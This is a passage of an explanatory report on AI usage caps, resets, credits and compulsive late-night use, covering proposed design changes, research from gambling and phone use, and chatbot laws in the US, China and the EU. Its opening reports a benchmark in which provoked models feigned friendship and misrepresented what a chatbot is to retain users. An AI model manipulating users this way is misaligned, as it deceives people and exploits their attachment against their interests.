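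*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies with 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and used other AI models to judge the answers. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to make friends with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. The judges found it in 77% of answers on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus scored 84%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

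These percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out bad behaviour. They took only one answer to each prompt, so they could not see whether a model would try to prolong a conversation that the user wanted to end. All 14 models are also out of date. The test is good evidence that models from every company tested could feign friendship when provoked, but it provides little evidence about whether today's products prolong conversations. It also can't show what the companies intended, since a model may pick up a friendly manner from its training data without anyone wanting it to retain customers.

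### Design, accident and incentive

Critics who say that usage caps hook people could mean that companies designed the caps to do so, that the caps do so by accident, or that companies have a growing incentive to exploit the effect.

There is little evidence that AI companies designed usage caps to encourage compulsive use, and the explanations given for the caps don't depend on it. According to NE Herald, Turley has said that ChatGPT subscriptions began as a way to manage demand when servers were under strain. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Starving Genies*, doubts that computing shortages explain the caps, because three providers with different chips and data centres cut their limits at the same time. He thinks they wanted to show investors a path to profit. A reader replied that long agent sessions had been cut more than single answers, which looks more like a response to computing costs.

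Beck also argues that caps push keen users into paid plans, and calls this "the conversion pressure the companies actually want". That gives companies a motive to make users impatient. They can want impatient users to upgrade without wanting them to lose sleep, though both may happen. Referral rewards and resets that expire are clearly deliberate, but they could be ordinary marketing.

Flat-fee pricing fits better with the explanation that caps encourage compulsive use by accident. A provider earns least from a customer who stays up to use every last token, so it is unlikely to set out to create more of them. The evidence that caps have this effect at all is mostly anecdotal. If the effect is accidental, caps are not dark patterns under the definition Zagal and his co-authors used for games, which requires intent, even though users lose just as much sleep.

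Once users have complained about an effect, a company can't keep calling it accidental forever. In July, Sottiaux, the head of Codex, polled users on whether there were too many resets and received a few thousand responses, so OpenAI at least knew the resets might be unwelcome.

The evidence that the incentive is growing is much stronger. OpenAI's advertising revenue rose tenfold in about five months, and credits and paid resets now let providers earn money from heavy use that would lose money under a flat fee. OpenAI is also under pressure to sell more ads. The Daily Upside reported that in April the company forecast $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026. Even if ads had earned at the August rate since their launch, they would have brought in only about $550 million by the end of August. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would have to earn almost $2 billion in the last four months of the year,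 at nearly six times the August rate.

Anthropic warned in its statement on ads that such incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Within nine months, OpenAI moved from showing ads below answers to showing them while users wait for answers. That is consistent with Anthropic's warning, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise about time spent. In a March update on the test, OpenAI reported no effect on users' trust and said that few people dismissed the ads, but neither result measures how long people stay. The company could settle the question by showing ads to a random half of its free users and publishing how much time each half spends in ChatGPT and how often they are still using it after midnight.

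## Which design changes have been proposed, and do they work?

Most proposals for changing usage caps come from subscribers, who post them on the companies' forums. They want to keep their unused allowance and to avoid having to stop halfway through a job. People who worry about compulsive use have suggested other measures, such as time limits, delays and reminders to take a break.

No published trial appears to have tested any of these design changes on people who have trouble stopping their use of an AI assistant. The closest evidence comes from research on phone use and gambling.

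| Problem | Proposal | Evidence | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to use up an allowance | Rollover of unused allowance | Untested | Savings make a longer binge possible |
| | Gradual refill | Untested | Sleep still costs allowance once the meter is full |
| | Daily caps | Untested | A new deadline every evening |
| | Borrowing from the next period | Untested | People may borrow too much |
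| Interrupted work | Warnings before the limit | Untested | A reason to hurry |
| | Agents that resume by themselves | Untested | More finished work to check |
| Loss of control | Limits people set themselves | Worked on phones | Easy to override or avoid |
| | A pause before an app opens | Promising on phones | An agent can keep working during the pause |
| | Break reminders | Weak effect in gambling | People learn to click past them |
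| | Long forced breaks | Mixed results in gambling | Stronger cravings |

### Keeping what you don't use

The code editor Cursor gives its subscribers a monthly allowance of AI use. In *Feature Suggestion*, a post on its forum, a user asks for "token banking", which would let developers save unused tokens for a busier month. Another Cursor user's *Feature Request* says the company once turned down a similar idea because people who ran out could carry on in a slower mode. Cursor has since dropped that mode, so the reason no longer applies.

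OpenAI doesn't carry over unused Codex allowance either, according to a reply to jiaobinshi in *Questions about an unexpected Codex usage reset and new quota period*.

Rollover could affect sleep. The user quoted in *Claude’s (Weekly) Limits* used to run out of usage at night, set an alarm for when the five hours were over, and get up to continue drafting a hobby project.

Suppose a plan provides 100 units every five hours and has no weekly cap. A subscriber runs out just before midnight, gets 100 new units at midnight and sleeps until eight. A hard reset at five in the morning adds nothing because the allowance is still at 100, so the subscriber loses 100 units they could have used by getting up at four.

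Suppose unused units accumulate up to a week's worth. With 33.6 windows in a week, the maximum is 3,360 units. The refill at five adds 100 units to the 100 already there, so the subscriber wakes up with 200. They would have to stay away for about a week before they lost any.

A *Feature Request* on Google's developer forum proposes refilling the usage allowance gradually to avoid a "hard cliff". At 20 units an hour, with a maximum of 100, an empty allowance would be full after five hours. A subscriber who waited another three hours before using it would lose 60 units.

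| Design | Units at 8 a.m. | Units lost overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reset to 100 every five hours | 100 | 100 |
| Gradual refill of 20 an hour, up to 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 100 more every five hours, up to 3,360 | 200 | 0 |

The gradual refill has the same drawback as lives in Candy Crush, because sleep still costs the subscriber something when the maximum is low.

On a plan with a weekly cap, missing one window rarely matters, but the same reasoning applies to the end of the week. A subscriber with 400 of 1,000 weekly units left on the last evening loses whatever they don't use before a hard reset. With rollover, they could go to bed and start the next week with 1,400.

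Rollover's main drawback for the provider is a higher peak load. With hard resets, 1,000 subscribers can together use at most 100,000 units in any window. If each had saved 3,360 units and they all spent them in the same window, the provider would need 33.6 times as much computing capacity. They would never all do that, but many might spend their savings on the same day when a new model is released. The provider would also have to pay for work that subscribers now never request, so it might offer a smaller allowance.

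Rollover would help someone like Naz Avo, who skipped sleep because he had some of his daily limit left. It would not help people who use their full allowance in every window, since they have nothing to save. It could also make a binge longer. Someone who normally uses 100 units in two hours would return from two days away with at least 900, enough for 18 hours without a stop. A provider could limit both the binge and the peak load by letting people use no more than, say, 200 units per window. The peak load could then at most double, and the binge would end after four hours.

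### Changing the deadline

A *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum asks for daily limits in Codex, pointing out that a developer can use up the weekly allowance in a day or two and then lose access to the main models for up to six days. In *Replace monthly quota with shorter reset periods (weekly/hourly) like Claude Code*, a Cursor user also asks for limits that reset more often, partly to help people regulate their own use.

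Shorter periods prevent long lockouts, but a daily cap could lead more people to use up leftover credits every evening. The OpenAI proposal would partly avoid this by letting people carry over a small share of each day's unused allowance.

Another option is to let people borrow from their next period's quota. *Using next period's quota before finishing this period's quota* suggested that Cursor allow this and shorten the billing cycle to match. Cursor replied that it had no plans to, and that people who run out can pay for extra use or upgrade. Borrowing would be free, but players in the scarcity experiments tended to borrow too much.

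Banked resets let subscribers choose when to refill their allowance, though some expect more from them than they provide. One user in *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex* ran out two days before a scheduled refill, applied a banked reset, and was upset to lose the scheduled refill. Because a reset starts a new week, this one was worth two days' allowance, about 29% of a week's. OpenAI could avoid such disappointments by showing users that figure before they confirm a reset. Another user hoped to receive a banked reset for not using Codex for a week, which would amount to rollover.

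In *Request*, someone suggested banked resets and referral rewards for Google's coding tool Antigravity, but the reply began "Please don't."

A predictable schedule helps only people who can see it. *[Feature Request] Stop the Quota Guessing Game* reports that Google's tools could show 100% of the five-hour allowance remaining when the weekly one was almost gone, so a few prompts locked users out for several days. Google could fix this by showing both allowances together.

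A provider could also hold any refill due between midnight and 7 a.m. until morning and then give the full amount, so users would have no reason to set an alarm for it. People who work nights would need to choose different hours for the hold.

### Letting the work continue without the person

If an agent can finish a job by itself, its user has less reason to stay up waiting for a usage limit to reset. Claude warns people as they approach a limit and tells them when they can continue, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*. The warning gives them time to find a sensible place to stop, but it may also make them rush to fit in one more task.

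Since August 2026, users of the Claude Code desktop app have also been able to tick a box that makes it retry the interrupted step after the session limit resets. They have to leave the session open, and the option doesn't apply to the weekly limit (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Claude Code limits, explained* (ccclub, 2026), a guide from the makers of a usage tracker, recent versions of Claude Code can also hold an interrupted task and continue it shortly after the reset.

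Codex can also keep a job going by applying a banked reset automatically, but it may use one the person was saving. If a reset is used unexpectedly, OpenAI tells people to check their history and turn the feature off.

Automatic continuation seems the most useful of these features for sleep. A developer who reaches the cap at 11 p.m., with a refill due at 1 a.m., can go to bed and find the work finished in the morning. It is less useful to someone who stays up because they enjoy watching the agent work or no longer trust it after a few bad results. Nobody appears to have measured whether people who use automatic continuation sleep more.

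Credits also prevent interruptions, but once a subscriber has turned them on, Claude continues past the limit without asking and only displays a message. Anthropic could instead ask each time whether to use them, and include stopping for the night as an option.

### Reminders to take a break

Changes to resets won't help people who chat late into the night without reaching a usage cap. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions. In its sample message, OpenAI asks whether this is "a good time for a break" and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which is labelled as a way to end the chat. People have to click or tap past the message to continue, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*.

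OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear, but its announcement gave no figures on how many people take a break.

Gambling research suggests that reminders may get few people to stop. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-up messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive spins on an online slot machine. About 0.7% of players stopped after a simple message, and about 1.4% stopped after one that also included information on how unusual such long sessions were and corrections of common false beliefs about gambling. But someone who has just played 1,000 spins may be especially hard to interrupt, and ChatGPT's reminders reach a much wider range of people.

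A break that lasts several minutes is harder to ignore. The randomised trial of different breaks covered 21,129 customers of a Norwegian online gambling operator, some of whom also saw how much they had won or lost in the past 24 hours, according to *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* reports that people stayed away disproportionately longer after a 15-minute break than after a five-minute or 90-second one. This is encouraging, but a longer break doesn't necessarily mean less gambling over the week, and some students in a laboratory had stronger cravings after longer breaks.

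A chatbot could apply this by offering to close the conversation for 15 minutes. A forced break would be riskier, because some people turn to a chatbot when they are distressed and have nobody else to talk to at that hour.

Some laws now require a different reminder, that the chatbot is not human. According to MSUToday (2026), researchers are concerned that the evidence for repeating this message is weak. One of them, Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, argues in UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. If so, they learn nothing new from the reminder, and it may encourage attachment. It could also upset people who are already sad that their companion isn't real. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases this could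 contribute to suicidal thoughts.

### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, went much further than a reminder in October 2025, when it limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day. It was facing lawsuits from families at the time. It planned to reduce the limit over the following weeks and end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that minors lost access to open-ended chat on that date.

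The time limit was therefore a way to wind down the service for minors, and it lasted less than four weeks, which was too short to tell whether two hours a day would have been a good permanent rule. Two hours is also a high limit, since the man in Vasiliu's clinical case, whose sleep and work suffered, talked to his virtual lovers for about that long each day.

Character.AI promised minors other ways to be creative, such as making videos and stories with its characters. A similar approach helped the roleplayers studied by Shen and colleagues, who often did better replacing the habit than simply trying to stop. But those users had chosen to cut down, while Character.AI removed the chats whether or not people were ready.

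A limit for minors also depends on knowing who is a minor. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about Character.AI's planned age checks, although child safety advocates praised the decision. Teenagers who pass as adults or move to another chatbot would escape the limit.

### Limits people set for themselves

Some developers have set their own rules. Bhavin Sheth, the founder of a software company, told LeadDev that a fixed stopping time had helped him a bit. He used to stop when he got stuck, but with AI he kept going. Avo, who now closes his laptop by six, also keeps an 11 p.m. bedtime. A rule like this is free and works with every AI service at once, but developers have to enforce it on themselves when they want to continue.

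Software can help people limit their own use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a trial in which American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen 60% also received a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted. When time ran out, some could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all.

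Over 12 weeks, people with the limit-setting feature spent 22 fewer minutes a day on these apps than the control group, a reduction of 16%. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones strict enough to affect them and kept using them into the final weeks. They were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they were happy with their habits.

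*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports results for 1,933 participants in a trial of a feature that let people set limits on their phone use. Those with the feature reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones. Their general well-being improved only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. The trial took place early in the pandemic, and the participants were not typical of American adults. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and they expect the feature would have had a smaller effect without that help.

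In a separate part of the trial, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less during the three weeks of payments, and still 12 minutes a day less in the last three weeks of the study. If AI use is habit-forming in the same way, a temporary limit might have some lasting benefit.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time participants spent on these apps, but the effect varied widely. The problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. This is a good argument for letting people choose their own limits, because a strict limit for everyone would annoy many people who don't need it and might still be too loose for those who do.

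### A short delay

A limit that people can cancel with one tap is easy to ignore, while one they can't change may lead them to delete the app. Allcott and colleagues see a delay before extra time is granted as a compromise. Someone who asks for more time at 11 p.m. but won't get it until 11:20 may have lost the urge by then. Allcott and colleagues have not yet published a comparison of the different delays in their trial, so the best length is unknown.

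The phone app one sec makes people wait a few seconds when they try to open a distracting app, then asks whether they still want to. David Grüning, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and Frederik Riedel, who created one sec, tested it in 2023 with 280 users over six weeks. People gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the chosen apps, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The users had chosen to install one sec and the study had no control group, so some of them might have cut back anyway.

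A randomised trial of a similar app, Wellspent, had mixed results (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026, *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*; summarised in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*). Wellspent displays a full-screen message when someone reaches the time limit they set. Users spent less time on the apps they found most problematic and scored lower on problematic smartphone use in general. But their problematic use of social media apps did not improve significantly, so they seem to have saved time without gaining much control over those apps. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes Wellspent.

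Few studies have tested delays. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a review of 32 studies, found that ten used self-monitoring, such as showing people their screen time, and only five used some form of friction.

Delays would need to change to work with coding agents. If an agent keeps running while a developer waits 20 minutes for more time, there may be a new result when the wait ends, which makes it harder for the developer to stop. The app could let the agent continue but hide its results until morning. Quiet hours, during which a product is unavailable or sends no messages, would be a simple way to do this. Parents can already set such hours for a teenager's ChatGPT account.

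Turning off notifications may help less than it seems. Philip Ward kept checking the Claude app in case an agent needed him, and a reliable alert might have made that unnecessary. Daytime alerts that a task has finished are therefore worth keeping, unlike messages that only invite people to come back, though this too is untested.

### Experiments with slower chatbots

In the most relevant recent experiment on chatbots, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to complete short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately inconvenient ones. One required a prompt of at least 20 words. Another hid its answer unless the user held down four keys at once, which left no hand free to copy the text. A third required people to draft their own answer before it would reply, and a fourth responded only with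 questions.

With each of the six obstacles, people felt more ownership of what they had written but found the tasks harder. They adapted in different ways, and the same obstacle could help one person think and hinder another, depending on what they were trying to do.

Chen and Gero wanted to keep people involved in their work, not to reduce their chatbot use. They considered adding a long wait before each answer, but dropped the idea because it risked feeling like a punishment in such short exchanges. They accept that long waits may suit a product meant to discourage use.

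All six designs in the experiment made the tasks take longer, so a slower chatbot may not get people to bed earlier. Someone determined to finish a piece of writing before going to sleep would have stayed up later.

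## What does the law require of products that hold attention?

Companies can add or drop break reminders unless a law requires them. Several laws now require them, but lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for chatbots that act as friends or partners. These laws so far do little for an adult who stays up late using a coding agent, though a European Commission proposal could change that.

### The clause California dropped

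In 2025 California's legislature considered SB 243, a bill about companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. According to a California Senate analysis, an early version would have required operators to try to stop their chatbots from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or after a varying number of actions. These reward patterns are close to the variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules that Ferster and Skinner tested on pigeons. Another California Legislature analysis used the term "variable reinforcement schedule".

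It isn't obvious what counts as a reward from a chatbot. If a good answer counts, no operator could have complied with the clause, because every chatbot gives good answers unpredictably. A narrower reading, limited to points and prizes, would not have covered most of what critics compare to a slot machine. The clause also covered encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which might have applied to any chatbot that ends its answers with a question.

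The clause was still in the bill when an Assembly committee approved it by nine votes to one in July 2025. The Assembly almost certainly removed the clause on 4 September. FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2025) lists that day's amendment as the first since the vote, and the summary of the amended bill in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) does not mention rewards. A digest on CalMatters shows the old wording immediately followed by the notice requirement that replaced it.

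The California Assembly lists a coalition of trade groups, including TechNet, as opposing the bill when it still contained the clause. The groups may have pushed for the clause's removal, but they opposed the whole bill, so their opposition is only weak evidence that they did.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires break reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, the operator must remind these users at least every three hours of continuing conversation that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must tell adults that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. For users of any age, operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm.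 People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A teenager who talks to an AI companion for two and a half hours every night, and sleeps badly because of it, may never see a reminder that appears only after three hours.

### New York and Washington

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects adults as well as minors. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human. Operators need to give this opening notice only once a day, but they must repeat it at least every three hours if a conversation continues. Like California, New York also requires a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

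The governor's announcement, published by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, puts the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". The heading overstates the requirement. Someone who talks to a companion from 9 p.m. until 4 a.m. would see a notice at 9 p.m., midnight and 3 a.m., and none of the notices would have to suggest stopping.

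Only New York's attorney general can enforce the state's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. In California, users themselves can sue.

Washington State's HB 2225, a 2026 law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer in purpose to California's deleted clause. It bars operators from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, such as having a chatbot urge a child to come back for emotional support or act hurt when the child wants to leave. The ban covers emotional pressure from a companion, not the timing of rewards, so a provider could still refill allowances at random.

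### China's two-hour reminder

In December 2025, China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human communication and thinking and interact emotionally with users. The draft would have required these services to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Companion services would also have had to make it easy for users to leave.

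Five government agencies published the final rules on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Providers that don't comply can be held liable, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The two-hour figure comes from the draft, so the final threshold may differ.

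The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered it an important open question whether the draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. A general assistant may help a user with a spreadsheet and later comfort the same user. If one emotional conversation is enough to bring an assistant under the rules, the rules would cover most chatbots. A coding agent that only writes and tests software would be much harder to include.

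### Did China's limits on games work?

China restricts games much more than any of these laws restrict chatbots. From November 2019, it limited players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021, it limited them to playing only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

David Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using records of more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts in China. They found no fall in heavy play. It was 1.14 times as likely on an account in any given week after the rules took effect, but the team had decided in advance that anything less than a doubling was too small to matter. They also found no fall when they checked the 2021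 rules.

The dataset is enormous, but it doesn't include players' ages, and the rules applied only to minors. Suppose minors had a tenth of the heavily used accounts, and the rules stopped half of those minors from playing heavily. The number of heavily used accounts would fall by only 5%, and a small increase among adults would hide it. The rules could therefore have worked quite well for children without showing up in these figures.

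The data also cover only one part of the industry, and publishers in other parts may have enforced the rules more strictly. People sometimes share accounts, so the records can't distinguish a child who escapes the limit by borrowing a parent's account from an adult who plays a lot.

So the study casts doubt on whether a national time limit reduces heavy play overall, but it doesn't show that lockouts fail for the people they apply to. A lawmaker who wanted to limit AI use by age would face the same problems with borrowed accounts, and would also have to decide whether an agent working while its owner sleeps counts as use by the owner.

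### Europe's proposed off switch

The European Union had no official legal definition of "addictive design" in August 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025). Two proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, now use the term in their operative provisions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes this as a first for an EU legislative text.

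The European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, including to companies outside the EU that sell to EU consumers. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on a text before it can become law, and companies would then have 12 months to comply.

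Article 17 deals with addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as examples. Companies would have to let adults switch such features off. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the duty would cover features designed to encourage compulsive use and those that a company could reasonably foresee having that effect. A company therefore could not defend a feature simply by saying that it had not intended this effect. The definition of a dark pattern by Zagal and colleagues is narrower because it requires intent.

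The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves users to disable the features themselves. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choices so tedious that people blamed the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. Because the figure covers only those supporters, it is weak evidence of what the general public wants.

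The phone trial by Allcott and colleagues partly supports both sides. Optional limits reduced use, but the participants had help with the settings. An off switch deep in a menu would probably help fewer people.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company, including one that runs a free chatbot with ads, could therefore break the rules by manipulating someone into staying for another hour, even if they bought nothing.

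The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in the biggest cross-border cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

### From game coins to AI credits

In March 2025, the joint network of European consumer authorities published seven principles on how existing law applies to in-game currencies that players buy, such as coins and gems. Among other things, sellers should show prices in real money, avoid making people buy more currency than they want, and respect the 14-day right to withdraw from a purchase if the currency is unused. The principles are guidance and do not bind courts.

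Article 14 of the proposed act would give companies a specific legal duty to show the real-money value of anything they sell for a paid virtual currency. When there is no direct value, Petrov explains in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026), the company would calculate it from the full amount paid, ignoring bulk bonuses and promotions. If 1,000 coins cost €10 and come with 250 free, each coin counts as 1 cent, not 0.8 cents. An item that costs 1,000 coins would show a price of €10, although a player who used the bonus might think of it as €8.

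The same rule would be useful for AI credits. If a provider sold 1,000 credits for €40, the small bug fix in Morph's estimate would cost 15 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol and 75 cents on GPT-6 Astra, which is much easier to judge than 3.75 and 18.75 credits. But while the price of a sword in a game is known before the player buys it, the cost of a bug fix depends on how many attempts the agent needs, which may be three or thirty. The proposal allows an estimated value, but a range as wide as OpenAI's "5 to 45 messages" would not help much.

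It is unclear whether AI credits would count as a virtual currency. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) describes Article 14 as a rule for games, while the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog refers more generally to "traders". Game companies have objected strongly to tighter rules on currencies, which Supercell's chief executive, Ilkka Paananen, warned in 2025 could "cripple the industry". AI companies would have less to lose, since GitHub already prices its credits at one cent each.

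### What about an adult with a coding agent?

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover an adult's coding agent? | Could it govern resets or expiring credits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Not if the agent is purely a work tool | No |
| New York's companion law | In force | No | No |
| Washington's HB 2225 | In force from January 2027 | No | Very unlikely |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | Unlikely without emotional interaction | Unlikely |
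| EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI | In force | Yes | Only in an extreme case |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Yes, for personal use | Possibly |

New York's law excludes systems that businesses use solely for employee productivity, and any system used primarily for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Coding agents clearly fall under that exclusion, but general assistants are harder to place. Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argued that even a hotel's virtual concierge might fall under California's SB 243 if guests enjoyed chatting with it. By that reasoning ChatGPT could too, but adults would still get no break reminders. The protocol on suicide and self-harm would cover them, and they might see a notice that ChatGPT is an AI, which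 most users presumably know.

The EU's AI Act is already in force and has no exception for work tools. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that lied to keep a distressed user talking. It almost certainly would not cover a usage allowance that expires on Friday, because the provider states the date openly and the expiry is part of the sales terms, not something the AI does.

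The proposed Digital Fairness Act is the most likely to cover usage caps, but only for consumers, whom EU law defines as people acting outside their trade or profession. Someone who pays for Claude to build a family game at weekends is a consumer, but a freelance programmer who buys the same plan for client work generally is not. Many of the developers who described losing sleep were working on products or for employers, so the act might not protect them.

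For those it does cover, some parts of the resets would be easy to regulate. The banned practices include repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, which could apply to a provider that keeps offering a paid reset to someone who has declined. A subscriber could also ask to switch off surprise resets. Someone who has saved most of their allowance for a big job can lose by an early reset, and might prefer to keep the original timetable.

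The currency rule would change little for paid resets, which are already priced in money. It probably wouldn't apply to resets earned by inviting friends, because these resemble loyalty points, which the proposal excludes. The act would also ban the sale of pay-to-progress features to minors. A paid reset somewhat resembles such a feature, but that rule applies to games.

Expiring credits and allowances are the hardest case. Switching off expiry would let unused allowances roll over, which would change what the subscriber has bought and could increase the provider's peak load. A provider could reasonably argue that expiry exists to control costs. A regulator would need evidence that expiry foreseeably encourages compulsive use to treat it as an addictive feature, and so far the evidence is mostly individual accounts. The Commission could later extend the list of addictive features without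 a new law, so a trial comparing expiring allowances with ones that roll over could have legal consequences.
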